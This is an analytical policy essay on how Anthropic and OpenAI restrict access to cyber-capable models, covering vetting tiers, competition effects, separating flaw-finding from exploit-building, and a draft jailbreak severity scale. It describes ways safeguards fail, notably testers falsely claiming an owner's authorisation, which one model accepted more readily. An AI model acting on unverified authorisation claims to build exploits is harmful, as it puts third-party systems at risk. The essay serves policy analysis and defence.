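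In November Anthropic again released one model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, but Claude Mythos 5.2 requires vetting, except for customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code and tracks repairs. Pogorelec reports that in a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The gap is modest, but those flaws were already public, and the better model may help most with the hardest unpublished ones.

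OpenAI began with broader access than Anthropic. In April, when Anthropic was admitting about 40 organisations, OpenAI was already verifying security workers and giving the most trusted a less restricted model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By August it had two tiers, described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general models without the outer filters. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, for people authorised to build exploits and test defences.

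OpenAI, which sells the models, wrote and ran a test of how often they completed advanced requests, such as ones to combine exploits or get past a login. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, the Blue version 2.0% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the filters therefore made almost no difference on these tasks, because the model's training made it refuse. The requests were deliberately extreme, so Blue may still be useful for ordinary defence, but a defender who needs an exploit has to qualify for Red.

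OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September under similar rules. Anyone could use it for tasks such as reviewing code, but OpenAI blocked it from building exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities, and Blue users were to get them later.

### Who gets left out, and who gets in

Under the October rules, the X-ray company could probably get Defense access within days. Having an outsider attack the program before release would be harder, because the tester would need Red Team access and a separate approval to work for clients. A small testing firm without formal accreditation has to be at least a year old and employ two certified testers, and a freelancer can't apply for that tier at all. Many independent researchers work alone, so this excludes some very good ones.

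In June, Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that cost and constantly changing access rules made it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized firms to use the strongest American models consistently. Access has since widened. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for open-source security and the first version of the scanning product that uses Mythos. Scanning suits small firms because they can get a list of flaws without an expert to direct the model.

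Foreign defenders depend on decisions in Washington. When the Commerce Department partly lifted its June restrictions, it cleared about 100 American organisations without publishing their names, according to *Policy Pulse*. Glasswing partners abroad had to wait. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly received Mythos Preview, so foreign institutions are not shut out entirely (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). But a foreign grid operator that wants the top tier must now let American officials review its application, and some governments will dislike that.

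Staged access also affects competition. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were among the first Glasswing partners. OpenAI later let all three build its models into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A start-up that waits three months for the same access may lose its customers to them. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that selective access lets the companies make money from dangerous abilities while controlling them. Anthropic also has its own security product, Claude Security, and decides whether that product's rivals may use its best model. Nothing suggests that it has abused this position. A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, but to the same company,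 which can also withdraw access at its sole discretion.

A private company can vet people faster than a licensing office and can see what they do afterwards, but a government would have to follow its own rules and answer to a court. A reasonable compromise would leave the vetting to the companies but require them to publish their criteria, treat competitors equally, and let an outside body hear appeals.

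Vetting also lets some of the wrong people in. Peter Williams, the Trenchant executive who sold stolen exploits to a Russian broker, would probably have passed every check in the table. Identity checks reveal little about what a person will do next. A tester with a valid account can tell the model that a network's owner has authorised an attack, and the model can't verify it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. By default, the company requires vetted users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. This might catch a careless insider, but it does little to stop someone from stealing an exploit that was built legitimately.

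### Can finding stay open while exploit building is restricted?

Much of this trouble seems avoidable if everyone can use a model to look for flaws but only vetted people can use it to build exploits. The Wassenaar states did something similar when they exempted reports of flaws from their controls on intrusion software. Restricting only exploit building also fits the evidence about Mythos Preview, whose lead over older models was clearer in building exploits than in finding flaws.

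Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 is close to this. The company blocks the model from generating exploits automatically, but wants to let it find any flaw that other widely available models can find, because knowing what to fix helps defenders more than attackers. It blocks only what it calls high-uplift finding, meaning the search for very complex flaws that usually take a top expert to find. The rule loosens as rivals catch up, which is an advantage, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows before a code review whether the worst flaw will be easy or hard to find.

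Defenders need exploits too. A maintainer with 50 reports and one free afternoon wants proof that a flaw is real and serious, and a working exploit is the best proof. Claude rated far more of its findings severe than the maintainers did, and a demonstration would settle many of those disagreements. If a model can report flaws but not demonstrate them, maintainers who are already overloaded have to weed out the false reports themselves.

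In Luta Security's post, Katie Moussouris objected to the June shutdown, arguing that finding, fixing and testing form one loop that no developer can split without weakening defence. A test of a patch has to attempt what the patch prevents, so it will often work as a small exploit against any unpatched machine. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Alex Stamos of Corridor said more bluntly that officials had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research".

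The developers concede part of this. Anthropic classes secure coding and the repair of simple or already identified flaws as benign, and treats any block on such work as an error. OpenAI agrees that researchers must often determine whether an attacker could exploit a suspected flaw. The developers let vetted users carry out the whole process, as OpenAI does through its Red tier, and give everyone else the less risky parts. An executive at SpecterOps, the firm that helped AISI build its hardest test network, says that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not managed in weeks. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, but this account is consistent with the company's measurements.

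Moussouris is right about simple flaws. A tester can prove that the hospital program lacks a check by fetching a dummy file without logging in, and a thief can fetch real files the same way. A classifier that sees only the code could not allow the test and block the theft.

For well-defended software, the developers have the better argument. A test for a browser patch only has to trigger the flaw, while an attacker also has to take control of the machine without crashing it and get past its other defences. In Anthropic's evaluation with Firefox patches, Mythos Preview triggered 14 flaws but turned only eight into working exploits. A developer could let everyone generate a test that crashes the unpatched version, and reserve full exploits for vetted users. Some attackers would develop the crash into a full exploit, but that takes skill and time, or another model.

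### How serious is a jailbreak?

Any of these controls will sometimes fail, and in June nobody had an agreed way to say how badly. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The highest score is for work that matches or greatly speeds up an expert's.
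- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or task the same trick works on. A trick that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the trick into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the trick. One that is already public gets the full score.

The total puts the jailbreak in one of five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result if the formula seems to miss something, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring ends there and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

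Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, the severe Log4j flaw that an Alibaba engineer reported in 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that December, it would have been serious, because no other tool was known to find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, since every scanner detects the flaw. This scoring seems right, and it would stop officials from treating a jailbreak that reveals only well-known flaws as an emergency.

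The rule also suits Anthropic, which wrote it. The company found that weaker models could do everything Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5, so by its own account the jailbreak behind the June shutdown would rate CJS-0. Measuring against existing tools has a deeper problem too. If attackers can jailbreak three companies' models into finding the same hard flaw, each company could argue that its own jailbreak added nothing to what the other two offered. The baseline would need to leave out other jailbroken models, and the scorer shouldn't be the company whose product failed. CAISI already tests both models and safeguards, so it could do the scoring if it published the results.
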